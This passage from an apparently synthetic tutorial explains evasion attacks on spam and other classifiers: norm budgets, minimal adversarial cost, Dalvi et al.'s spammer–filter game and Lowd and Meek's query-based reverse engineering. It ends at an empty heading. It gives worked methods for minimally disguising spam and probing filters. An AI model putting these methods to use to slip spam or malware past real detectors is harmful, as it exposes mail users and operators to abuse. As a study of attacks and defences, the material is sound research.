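# Evasion attacks on trained classifiers: changing features within a norm budget

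## Trained classifiers and what it means to evade one

An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained classifier mislabel an input by changing the input. A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, or photographs by the object they show. Developers train it on correctly labeled examples, then run it on new inputs. The attacker acts at this later stage, altering an input but leaving the classifier unchanged. There is always some limit on the alteration. For example, a spammer who rewrites an advertisement until it reads like a note from a colleague will probably get past the filter, but the message will no longer advertise anything. Researchers therefore study how small a successful change can be, and how an attacker who knows little about the classifier could find it.

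### From an email to a score

A classifier does arithmetic, so software must first turn each object into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. For email, the usual method is the "bag of words", which Wittel and Wu describe in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. The software breaks the message into words, phrases and header items, and gives each its own position in the list. The entry is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not, or a number such as how often it occurs. Word order is lost, so "the bank paid the winner" and "the winner paid the bank" have the same feature vector. Lowd and Meek worked from 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, and still had just under 290,000 features after keeping only those that occurred at least ten times.

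A linear classifier attaches a weight to each feature, multiplies each feature's value by its weight, and adds up the results. The sum is the score, written w·x:

w·x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n

It then compares the score with a fixed threshold T. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines an input as malicious when its score exceeds T and benign otherwise, so a score equal to T counts as benign. The operator can change T, and a lower value blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail.

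The weights come from training. The naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the early 2000s, shows how. It estimates the odds that a message is spam by treating every feature as a separate piece of evidence:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legit | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ_i log [P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | legit)]

The first term on the right is the same for every message, so it can go into the threshold. Each remaining term compares how common a feature is in the two kinds of mail. If a word appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate mail, its presence adds ln(20), about 3.0, to the score. A word that appears in 1 percent of spam and 5 percent of legitimate mail adds ln(0.2), about −1.6.

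A spammer can exploit those negative contributions by adding innocent words. Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that features occur independently within each class. Each of twenty innocent words therefore lowers the score separately, even if the words make no sense together and the sales pitch above them has not changed. Filters trained by other methods have the same weakness. Lowd and Meek point out that a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) fits its weights to a different criterion but still ends up with a set of weights and a threshold.

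### A filter with four features

As an example, a toy filter checks for four words, recording 1 for present and 0 for absent, and has a threshold of T = 2. The spammer wants to send a message that contains the first two words and neither of the others. This message is the ideal instance, written x^A, which is the input the attacker would use if there were no classifier.

| Feature | Word | Weight w | Value in x^A | Contribution to the score |
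|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lottery | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | winner | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | agenda | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | raffle | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are w = (4, 2, −1, 1) and the message's features are x^A = (1, 1, 0, 0), so its score is 6. This exceeds the threshold T = 2, so the filter labels the message malicious. The gap is the distance between the score and the threshold, |w·x − T|, which is 4 here. To evade the filter, the spammer has to lower the score by at least that much. Adding "agenda" lowers it only to 5, and deleting "winner" lowers it only to 4. Deleting "lottery" lowers it to exactly 2, and the message passes.

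The number of words the spammer must change depends on the available weights as well as the gap in score. In this filter, the four features allow sixteen possible messages. Seven are benign, and none of those contains "lottery". With 290,000 features, nobody can list every possible message, so the attacker needs a search method.

The decision boundary is the set of points at which the label changes. For a linear classifier, these are the points where w·x = T, which form a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane (the flat equivalent in higher dimensions) if there are more. Linearity makes the attacker's task easier because adding "agenda" lowers the score by 1 whatever else the message contains. In a neural network or another nonlinear classifier, the boundary can bend, and the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. A classifier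 with many classes has boundaries between them, and an attacker may aim for one particular wrong label or for whichever is nearest.

### Measuring the size of a change

Subtracting the original feature vector from the altered one gives a change vector. Researchers usually measure its size with one of the l_p norms. Suppose the toy filter counts words, and a spammer with a longer message deletes three occurrences of "lottery" and adds four of "agenda". The change vector is (−3, 0, 4, 0).

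- l_0 counts the features that changed: 2.
- l_1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- l_2 is straight-line length: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- l_∞ is the largest single change: 4.

Strictly, l_0 is not a norm, because doubling every change doubles a norm but leaves l_0 the same. People still group it with the norms.

The attacker's budget is a limit on one of these measures, and the choice of measure determines which changes the budget allows. For example, the changes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have an l_1 size of 4. Under l_∞, the first has size 1 and the second has size 4, so an attacker with an l_∞ budget of 1 can change every feature, but none by more than 1. Under l_0, the first has size 4 and the second has size 1.

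The difference between these norms is visible in images. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, that l_2 and l_∞ limits lead to slight changes across all the pixels, which look like a faint blur, while an l_1 limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like scattered salt and pepper. When features record only whether a word is present or absent, each change has size 1, so l_0 and l_1 are equal, and l_∞ is 1 whether the spammer changes one word or all of them. An l_∞ limit of 1 would therefore not restrict the spammer at all.

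### Evasion and poisoning

A spammer who adds innocent words to a message may be attempting one of two attacks. In evasion, the spammer wants that message to get through the current filter. In poisoning, the spammer expects the filter's operator to retrain on the message and wants the retraining to go wrong. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, call attacks "causative" if they alter the training process through the training data and "exploratory" if they leave it alone. Evasion is exploratory. In the toy filter, it changes x while w and T stay fixed. Poisoning aims to change w and T, for instance by pushing the weight of "agenda" from −1 to something positive.

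Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, carried out an attack of that kind on SpamBayes, an open-source filter. Their attack messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. When the operator correctly marks these messages as spam, retraining raises the spam score of every word in them, so legitimate mail starts to look like spam. With 101 such messages, about 1 percent of a training set of 10,000, accuracy fell so far that most users would have had no reason to keep the filter. The attacker has to send more text than that percentage suggests, because the attack messages are so long. At 2 percent of the messages, the attack mail held more than six times as many words as the original training data.

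People in the spam business did not always distinguish evasion from poisoning. When *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence, both were called "Bayesian poisoning", and the review sorted attacks by whether they aimed to get spam delivered or to make the filter block good mail. But evasion and poisoning differ in what the attacker changes, and either can be used to get spam delivered. Graham-Cumming's own new attack did so by corrupting the training data. It flooded a self-retraining filter with messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, which diluted the spam probability of every real spam word. The attack barely worked, getting 101 of 3,417 spams through with 341,700 extra messages.

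The current terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) place poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment. They also describe a hybrid, the backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger the error. In practice the stages can overlap, since a filter that retrains every week uses the previous week's evasions as training data. An analysis of evasion treats the classifier as fixed between retrainings.

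### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute the score of any candidate message without sending it. An attacker on the toy filter can see from the weights that "lottery" supplies 4 of the 6 points, and so removes that word. Few real attackers have the full model, but white-box attacks are still worth studying because they give the worst case. A classifier that withstands an attacker with the full model should also withstand one who knows less.

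An attacker without the model may be able to build a substitute. The attacker collects similar data (spam is easy to get, other people's legitimate mail less so), trains a surrogate classifier on it, develops an attack against the surrogate, and uses that attack on the real target. Biggio and Roli distinguish an attacker who knows which learning algorithm the target uses from one who has to guess that as well. In either case, the surrogate's numbers need not all be accurate. A copy of the toy filter with weights (3, 2.5, −0.5, 1.5) has every weight wrong but still identifies "lottery" as the word to delete. If a copy ranked "winner" above "lottery", the spammer would delete "winner" instead, and the real score would only fall to 4, which is still malicious.

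An attacker who sees only labels submits an input and observes whether it passes, a test Lowd and Meek call a membership query. A spammer with an account on the target mail service can run these tests by sending messages to that account and checking which folder they land in. Graham-Cumming lists other leaks: non-delivery reports, error messages from the mail server, and web bugs (remote images that notify the sender when someone opens the message). Blocking the leaks stops this kind of attack.

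Some systems return a confidence score along with the label, and Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks on these as a separate, less restrictive case. In the toy filter, adding "agenda" lowers the score from 6 to 5 but leaves the label as "malicious". An attacker who can see the score learns that the word helps, while one who can see only the label learns almost nothing.

Researchers often describe label-only attacks as "black-box" or even "zero-knowledge". Biggio and Roli use both names, but add that such an attacker still knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data its developers trained it on. The attacker must also have some idea which features it uses. They give the example of a malware detector that watches programs as they run. Inserting code that never executes will not change its output, however many queries the attacker makes.

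### How the subject began

By 2004 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Biggio and Roli date the research field to that year, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed the contest between spammer and filter, assuming that each side knew the other's parameters. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption a year later. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what deep networks learn from images when they found that changes too small to notice could alter the label. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". Many later papers date the field from this work, which Biggio and Roli consider a mistake that led researchers to rediscover what was already known from work on spam and malware. Biggio had a stake in the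 question, having published gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers in 2013, but the dates of the spam papers support the argument. The term is now used for both lines of work, and Vassilev and colleagues apply it to the doctored spam of 2004 as well.

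## The attacker's problem: least cost, or greatest effect within a budget

The spammer facing the toy filter wants a message that gets through and still sells something. Researchers turn this into an optimisation problem in three main ways, all of which use a cost function a(x). This function measures what the attacker loses by sending x instead of the ideal instance x^A, so a(x^A) = 0. It may be an l_p norm of the change or a measure closer to financial loss.

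### Three formulations

In the least-cost form, the attacker looks for the cheapest input that the classifier labels benign:

minimise a(x) subject to w·x ≤ T

The cost of the solution is called the minimal adversarial cost, or MAC. Later work on attacks by query used it as the standard of comparison. In the toy filter example, if adding or deleting a whole word has a cost of 1, the MAC is 1, because the spammer only needs to delete "lottery".

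In the budget form, the attacker decides how much to spend and lowers the score as far as possible:

minimise w·x subject to a(x) ≤ B

With a budget of two words, the spammer deletes both "lottery" and "winner", and the score falls to 0.

In the third form, the attacker assigns a value G to evading the classifier and changes the input only if the MAC is less than G. Dalvi and colleagues use this rule.

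The least-cost and budget forms are equivalent for deciding whether evasion is possible, because evasion within B is possible exactly when MAC ≤ B. If some benign input costs at most B, the cheapest one does too, so MAC ≤ B. Conversely, if MAC ≤ B, the cheapest benign input is within the budget. This assumes that a cheapest benign input exists, which is true for the toy filter because a score equal to T counts as benign. The value G also acts as a budget, except that an attacker whose costs would equal G has no reason to attack.

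A method for one form can therefore solve the other. An attacker who can solve the budget form can try different budgets to find the smallest one that succeeds. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack based on this idea, which adjusts the budget during the search.

Papers use different names for the two forms of the problem. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, sort attacks into "minimum-norm" and "fixed-budget" families, and treat both as ways to handle one problem with two objectives, a wrong label and a small change. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call the same pair "min-radius" and "max-loss". They prefer the least-cost form for measuring robustness because it gives a number for every input. With a budget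 of 1, an attack fails on both a message with a MAC of 1.1 and one with a MAC of 50, so a test at that budget gives the same result for both.

The two forms produce different attacks, however. The least-cost message lies on the decision boundary, with a score of exactly 2 in the toy filter. If the operator lowers the threshold to 1.5, the filter blocks that message, but the two-word change scores 0 and still passes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) chose the budget form for this reason in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The extra margin also helps an attacker who works from a surrogate, because the surrogate's boundary will differ slightly from the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) notes that maximum-confidence attacks tend to transfer better between classifiers than minimum-distance ones, though they require more changes.

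### The least change that crosses a linear boundary

For a linear classifier and an l_p cost, the MAC has an exact formula. Write δ for the change vector, so that the attacker sends x^A + δ. The message passes if the change lowers the score by at least the gap:

w·δ ≤ −gap

Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can do. For any two vectors,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

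The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures the change. The dual of l_1 is l_∞, the dual of l_∞ is l_1, and l_2 is its own dual. Since |w·δ| must be at least the gap, it follows that

‖δ‖_p ≥ gap / ‖w‖_q

No successful change can be smaller than this. To show that the attacker can achieve it, take

δ_i = −gap × sign(w_i) |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q

The products w_i δ_i sum to −gap, and the l_p norm of δ is gap / ‖w‖_q. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) uses the same direction in its attack and credits it to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis. When p = 1, the exponent becomes infinite and the formula no longer applies directly, but the solution is to put the whole change on the feature with the largest weight.

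In the toy filter, the gap is 4 and w = (4, 2, −1, 1). The largest weight is 4, the Euclidean length of w is √22, and the absolute weights sum to 8.

| Cost measure | Dual norm of w | Cheapest change δ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 4 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 4/4 = 1 |
| l_2 | √22 ≈ 4.69 | (−0.73, −0.36, 0.18, −0.18) | 4/√22 ≈ 0.85 |
| l_∞ | 8 | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 4/8 = 0.5 |

The fractional solutions only make sense for features such as pixel brightness, since a word can't be half deleted. For yes-or-no features, they still give a lower bound because the formula also allows whole-word changes.

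For the budget form, *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the lowest score within an l_p budget ε is w·x − ε‖w‖_q. With an l_∞ budget of 0.5, the toy message's score can fall to 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, which is just low enough to evade the classifier.

With more than two classes, the attacker has several boundaries to choose from. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) applies the formula to each one, dividing the difference between two classes' scores by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest result is the MAC. For a nonlinear classifier, the paper replaces the weights with the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood of the input, and the formula gives a lower bound on the MAC instead of its exact value.

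### Limits on features

The l_∞ solution in the table lowers "raffle" from 0 to −0.5, but the value for a word cannot go below 0. If the attacker computes the solution and then resets "raffle" to 0, the score is 2.5 and the filter still blocks the message. The attacker therefore has to include the limits on feature values when solving the problem.

If every feature must stay between 0 and 1, "raffle" is already at its lower limit, so only the other three features can help. Their absolute weights add up to 7, so the l_∞ cost rises from 0.5 to 4/7 ≈ 0.57. The l_2 cost rises slightly, to 4/√21 ≈ 0.87. The l_1 cost stays at 1 because deleting "lottery" was already within the limits.

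Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms for all three norms under these limits. For l_1, the attacker changes the features in decreasing order of absolute weight, moving each as far as its limit allows, until the gap closes. For l_∞, the attacker increases a step size shared by all features, and each feature stops changing when it reaches its limit. Both methods mainly require sorting the features, so they are fast even with hundreds of thousands of them.

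Sometimes the limits make evasion impossible. If the spammer is selling lottery tickets and has to keep the word "lottery", changing the other features can lower the score only to 3, so the filter blocks the message whatever the budget. The attack in Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) solves such problems repeatedly, and when no permitted point lies on the boundary, it moves to the permitted point nearest to it. Biggio and colleagues mention another kind of limit, a feature that the attacker can increase but not decrease. A spammer who could only add words to the toy message could not lower its score below 5.

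### Prices for features

An l_1 cost treats all words alike, but a lottery spammer would much sooner add "agenda" than lose "lottery". Lowd and Meek allow for this with a linear cost function, which gives each feature its own price per unit of change:

a(x) = Σ_i a_i |x_i − x_i^A|

Suppose the costs per unit of change in the toy filter are (8, 2, 1, 1). The attacker now compares weight per unit of cost, which is 4/8 = 0.5 for "lottery" and 1 for each of the other words. "Lottery" is therefore the worst word to change, although it was the best when costs were equal. If features can take any value, the least cost is the gap divided by the best rate, 4/1 = 4, compared with 1 before. If the filter counts words, the attacker can achieve this by, for example, writing "agenda" four times.

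With features kept between 0 and 1, the spammer deletes "winner" at a cost of 2 and adds "agenda" at a cost of 1, which lowers the score by 3. The last point has to come from removing a quarter of "lottery" at a cost of 2, for a total of 5. If each word must be either present or absent, the spammer has to delete all of "lottery" at a cost of 8, which is enough without changing the other words. The same filter and costs therefore give a MAC of 4, 5 or 8, depending on which values the features may take.

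Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, list a penalty-based form of the problem alongside the least-cost and budget forms. The attacker minimises cost + λ × score, where λ sets how much a lower score is worth. In *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack* (2020), Chan teaches that all three forms give the same optimum if their parameters match. This holds for convex problems, such as a linear classifier with continuous features, apart from ties. It can fail when word features are either present or absent, because the problem is then not convex. With whole words and the costs above, no value of λ leads to the 8-unit solution. For λ below 1, the spammer changes nothing. Between 1 and 2, the best choice is to delete "winner" and add "agenda", which leaves the message blocked at a score of 3. Above 2, the spammer makes all three changes, at a cost of 11.

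### Why many small changes add up

The l_∞ cost is the gap divided by the sum of all the absolute weights, and that sum usually grows with the number of features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to explain why changes too small to see can alter the label of an image. If there are n features with an average absolute weight of m, and each can change by ε, the score can move by

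ε × m × n

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, each pixel can change by at most a twentieth of the range from black to white, and changing a single pixel of average weight by that amount moves the score by only 0.005. Changing all 784 pixels can move it by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise doesn't change the score on average, because its contributions cancel. If every weight in the example has size 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.14. The attacker's shift is 28 times as large, because every pixel change moves the score in the same direction. Under an l_1 budget, extra pixels don't help the attacker, who puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest weight.

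A linear classifier (logistic regression) trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary images. Its error rate rose to 99 percent when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered by that much.

Adding features makes a linear classifier easier to evade only if the average weight does not shrink in proportion. Doubling the resolution of an image quadruples the number of pixels, but if each new pixel has a quarter of the old weight, the sum of the weights is unchanged and so is the largest possible shift. How much the weights shrink depends on the data and the training.

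### A game between spammer and filter

The calculations so far assume a fixed filter. Dalvi and colleagues also asked what the operator should do, knowing that a spammer will make these calculations. They modeled the problem as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Nature supplies innocent and malicious inputs. Adversary may alter the malicious ones, at a cost for each feature changed, and earns a reward when one gets through. Classifier gains or loses utility depending on whether each label is right, and may also have to pay to measure a feature, as when a fraud investigator orders a background check. Their experiments don't test the effect of measurement costs, because measuring the features of an email costs almost nothing.

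Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists when every alteration costs either one unit or infinity. In general, the number of possible strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, so finding an equilibrium is infeasible. They instead consider one move by each player. The operator first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer finds the best response to it, and the operator then finds the best response to that spammer.

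### The minimum cost camouflage

The spammer's move is the least-cost problem with a menu of discrete changes. Replacing one value with another lowers the naive Bayes score by a known amount. Let z_iv be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to value v, and 0 otherwise. Let c_iv be the price of that change and d_iv the amount by which it lowers the score. The problem is then an integer program:

minimise Σ c_iv z_iv
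subject to Σ d_iv z_iv ≥ gap
and Σ_v z_iv ≤ 1 for each feature i

The first constraint ensures that the message gets past the filter, and the second prevents a feature from taking two values at once. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer sends it if its cost is less than the reward, and otherwise sends the original.

When all changes cost the same, the spammer can make the most effective change first, then the next, until the gap closes. When costs differ, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Dalvi and colleagues show this by reduction from the knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Each item becomes a possible change to the email, with the item's value as its cost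 and the item's weight as its effect on the score. The gap is set to the total weight of the items minus the bag's limit. The changes that the spammer leaves out can then have a combined effect no greater than that limit, and the spammer wants their total cost to be as high as possible. These changes correspond to the items that the hiker should pack, so a fast method for the spammer's problem would also solve the knapsack problem.

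The hardness matters less than it sounds. If the effects on the score are whole numbers, or the spammer rounds them to a fine grid, dynamic programming solves the problem by building up from smaller ones. Let F(i, s) be the least cost of lowering the score by at least s using only the first i features. For features that are either present or absent,

F(i, s) = the smaller of F(i−1, s) and c_i + F(i−1, s − d_i)

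The first option leaves feature i unchanged, and the second changes it and uses earlier features to achieve the rest of the required score reduction. The calculation below uses the toy filter with costs (8, 2, 1, 1). "Raffle" does not appear because adding it would raise the score.

| Reduction needed | "Lottery" only | "Lottery" and "winner" | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
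| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The gap is 4, so the minimum cost is 8, shown in the bottom right. A spammer who started with the changes that reduce the gap most per unit of cost would pick "winner" and "agenda", fail to close the gap with them, and end up with a total cost of 11. The running time grows with the product of the gap, measured in grid steps, and the total number of feature values, which is manageable for email.

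Dalvi and colleagues also give a quick test for messages that are not worth disguising. The spammer divides the gap between the message's score and the filter's threshold by the largest score reduction available per unit of cost. If the result is at least the value of delivery, the spammer can skip the search. In the toy filter the largest reduction is 1 per unit of cost, so a spammer who values delivery at 3 can give up at once. This test is the cost-weighted version of the dual-norm bound.

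### A filter that expects the disguise

The operator now knows how the spammer will disguise each message, and can work backwards. An ordinary naive Bayes filter that receives a message x′ estimates how likely a spammer is to write x′. The adversary-aware filter estimates how likely a spammer is to *send* x′, which includes every original that the spammer would have turned into it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

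Here A(x) is the message that the spammer sends when the original is x. Suppose the toy filter receives an email containing only "winner". Its score is 2, so the ordinary filter passes it. But if all word changes count equally, "winner" is also what a spammer would send in place of "lottery winner", because it is the smallest change that passes the ordinary filter. The aware filter therefore adds the probability of "lottery winner" to the evidence that the email is spam.

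Checking every possible original would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues shorten the search by proving that a partly disguised message has the same camouflage as the original. If the spammer turns x into x′ with three changes, a message with one of those changes already made also becomes x′. The filter can therefore start with messages that differ from x′ in one feature and skip any combination that includes a change it has ruled out. Summing over only the originals that differ from x′ in one feature gives a lower bound on the full sum, which was good enough in their experiments.

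Oddly, the formula makes the aware filter deliver blatant spam that the ordinary filter would catch, if the spammer could easily have disguised it. The modelled spammer would never send such a message undisguised, so its probability under P_A is zero. For the same reason, the filter delivers legitimate messages that happen to look like blatant spam, which Dalvi and colleagues count as a benefit. But a spammer who makes no changes at all could do well against this filter.

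### Results on spam

Their main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. A delivered spam was worth 20 to the spammer, who attacked in one of three ways:

- Adding words at a cost of 1 each, up to 20 words.
- Adding words at a cost of 0.1 per character, up to 200 characters.
- Replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each.

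For the operator, a correct label was worth 1 and a missed spam cost 1. Blocking a legitimate message cost 10, 100 or 1,000. With a penalty of 10, the filters made these errors:

| Attack | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked by naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked by aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported | 2 | not reported |
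| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Twenty added words were enough to get every spam past naive Bayes. Against either kind of padding, the aware filter was almost exactly as accurate as naive Bayes was without an attack. It was less accurate against synonyms but still caught most of the spam. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made both filters less likely to label a message as spam. Naive Bayes then missed 165 spams without an attack, and the aware filter missed 164 with added words and 229 with synonyms. On a second collection, in which more than half of the messages were spam, the attacks made the average utility of naive Bayes negative, which is worse than having no email to sort.

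Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds of word-adding, with the spammer learning a new naive Bayes model from the filter's latest labels each time. The aware filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but the players never settled on fixed strategies. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, which then appeared so often in spam that the next model no longer rated them as innocent. When the spammer dropped them, they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's utility alternated between two values.

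All of these results assume that each side knows the other's parameters. The spammer knows the filter's probabilities for every word, and the operator knows what each change costs the spammer and what a delivered message is worth. Dalvi and colleagues defend this assumption as standard in game theory. They concede that it is unlikely to hold in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. A spammer without the probabilities cannot compute the gap or the effect of any change, so cannot set up the integer program. An operator who guesses the spammer's reward too low will leave some originals out of the sum and underestimate the chance that a message is spam.

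The spammer in the single-round game also believes that the filter is ordinary naive Bayes, so he disguises his messages against a filter that the operator has already replaced. The figure of 93 missed spams therefore applies to a spammer who has not noticed the new filter. One who knew about it would start by looking for messages that it lets through. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) later criticised how the few existing defences for yes-or-no features, including this one, model the attacker's response.

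## Lowd and Meek: finding a cheap evasion by asking the classifier

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues analysed, the spammer could read the filter's probabilities and work out the smallest effective disguise before sending anything. Lowd and Meek gave the attacker much less information. Their attacker doesn't know the weights or the threshold, but can submit any input and see whether the classifier labels it malicious or benign. The attacker also starts with one malicious input, x^+, and one benign input, x^−. For a spammer, these could be a message that the filter blocked and one that it delivered. The spammer then has to find a message that gets through with little alteration, without submitting an unreasonable number of others first.

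### What the attacker has to find

Lowd and Meek called this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE learning. They measured success against the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), the lowest cost of any benign input. A benign input with that cost is an instance of minimal adversarial cost (IMAC), and there may be more than one. Because an exact optimum is sometimes too hard to find, they also defined the k-IMAC, the set of all benign inputs whose cost is at most k times the MAC.

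In the toy filter, if adding or deleting a word costs 1, the only IMAC is the message "winner", which the spammer gets by deleting "lottery". The 2-IMAC also contains two messages that cost 2, "winner agenda" and the message with none of the four words.

A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if some algorithm finds an IMAC for every classifier and cost function in those sets, using only polynomially many queries. It is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm finds a member of the k-IMAC instead. "Polynomially many" means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The size includes the number of features n, the length of the classifier with its weights written out in digits, and the length of the two starting inputs. The digits matter because an attacker needs more queries to determine a weight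 of 0.30517 than a weight of 0.3.

The definition limits queries but not computing time. This makes sense for spam, because each query is an email that the operator might notice, while the spammer's calculations are private.

Learnability also depends on the cost function. If every input costs the same, the attacker needs no queries, because x^− is already optimal. An attacker who has worked out the classifier exactly needs no further queries, whatever the costs are. Most of Lowd and Meek's results use their linear cost function, Σ_i a_i |x_i − x_i^A|, with every weight a_i greater than zero. In the uniform case, every a_i is 1, so if the features are words that are either present or absent, the cost is the number of words the spammer adds or deletes.

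### Evading a classifier and learning it

Computer scientists already had theories of how to learn an unknown classifier, the best known being probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution. It must, with high probability, produce a rule that disagrees with the true one on only a small share of inputs from the same distribution (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). The learner chooses both the probability and the share in advance.

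A PAC learner can therefore succeed despite being wrong about rare inputs, but an attacker who is wrong about them can fail, because the lowest-cost message that evades the filter may be one nobody has ever sent. ACRE learning assumes no distribution over inputs and measures success by the attacker's costs.

Active learning resembles evasion more closely, since the learner also chooses which inputs to ask about, but it still aims to learn the whole rule. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, explain the difference using the version space, the set of classifiers consistent with all the answers so far. An active learner tries to reduce the disagreement among these classifiers. An attacker can stop once it finds one input that is benign and close to the minimal cost under all of them, even if they disagree about almost everything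 else.

Evasion is often easier than learning, but for some classifiers it is much harder. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that labels two inputs, x′ and x″, benign and all others malicious. A Boolean formula (a rule built from "and", "or" and "not") can express this classifier in a length proportional to n. Suppose the attacker starts with x″, and x′ is the lowest-cost benign input. Querying any other input returns "malicious", which rules out only that input, so the attacker has to guess x′.

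With 30 words, there are more than a billion possible messages. Trying the messages closest to the ideal one first helps only if x′ is close to it. If x′ differs from the ideal message in 15 of the 30 words, about 155 million messages are at the same distance. Accepting a k-IMAC does not remove the problem. For any fixed k, x″ can have more than k times the adversarial cost of x′ while the number of candidates for x′ still grows exponentially with n.

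Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) had already made this kind of argument about a set containing a single unknown string of n bits. Someone who answers "no" for as long as possible can force the learner to make 2^n − 1 membership queries. A PAC learner needs a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n. The string will probably turn up among the examples if it is common, and if it is rare, the learner can guess another string and still have a low error rate.

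Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from a given class, an attacker with enough labelled examples can efficiently learn a close copy of it. They describe this as a significant generalisation of earlier work on ACRE learning. But the copy is guaranteed to be accurate only in the PAC sense, on inputs from the usual distribution. Angluin's hidden string belongs to a class that is easy to learn in that sense, yet a copy could be right on almost every input and still misclassify the one input the attacker needs.

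Some other formulas are easy for the attacker. Suppose the classifier flags every message that contains "lottery" and "winner" but not "agenda". The attacker starts from x^+ and flips one feature at a time, restoring each before trying the next. The label turns benign exactly when the flipped feature belongs to the rule, so the attacker learns the whole rule in n queries. If the classifier flags messages that meet any one of several single-word conditions, the same method works from x^−.

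Monotone k-DNF is a somewhat richer class, in which the classifier flags a message if it contains all the words in any one of several groups, each with at most k words. The attacker can learn such a rule in a number of queries proportional to n^k, then search all the benign inputs for the one that requires the smallest change to the original message. The search may take an enormous amount of computation, but it needs no further queries.

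A linear classifier cannot isolate two benign inputs the way the hard formula does. Suppose x′ and x″ are benign and differ in at least two features. Swapping their values for one of those features produces two new inputs with the same combined score, which is at most 2T. At least one of them must therefore score T or less, so it is benign too. This gives an attacker some hope of moving in small steps from a benign input that requires large changes to one that requires only small changes.

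### Measuring weights when features are continuous

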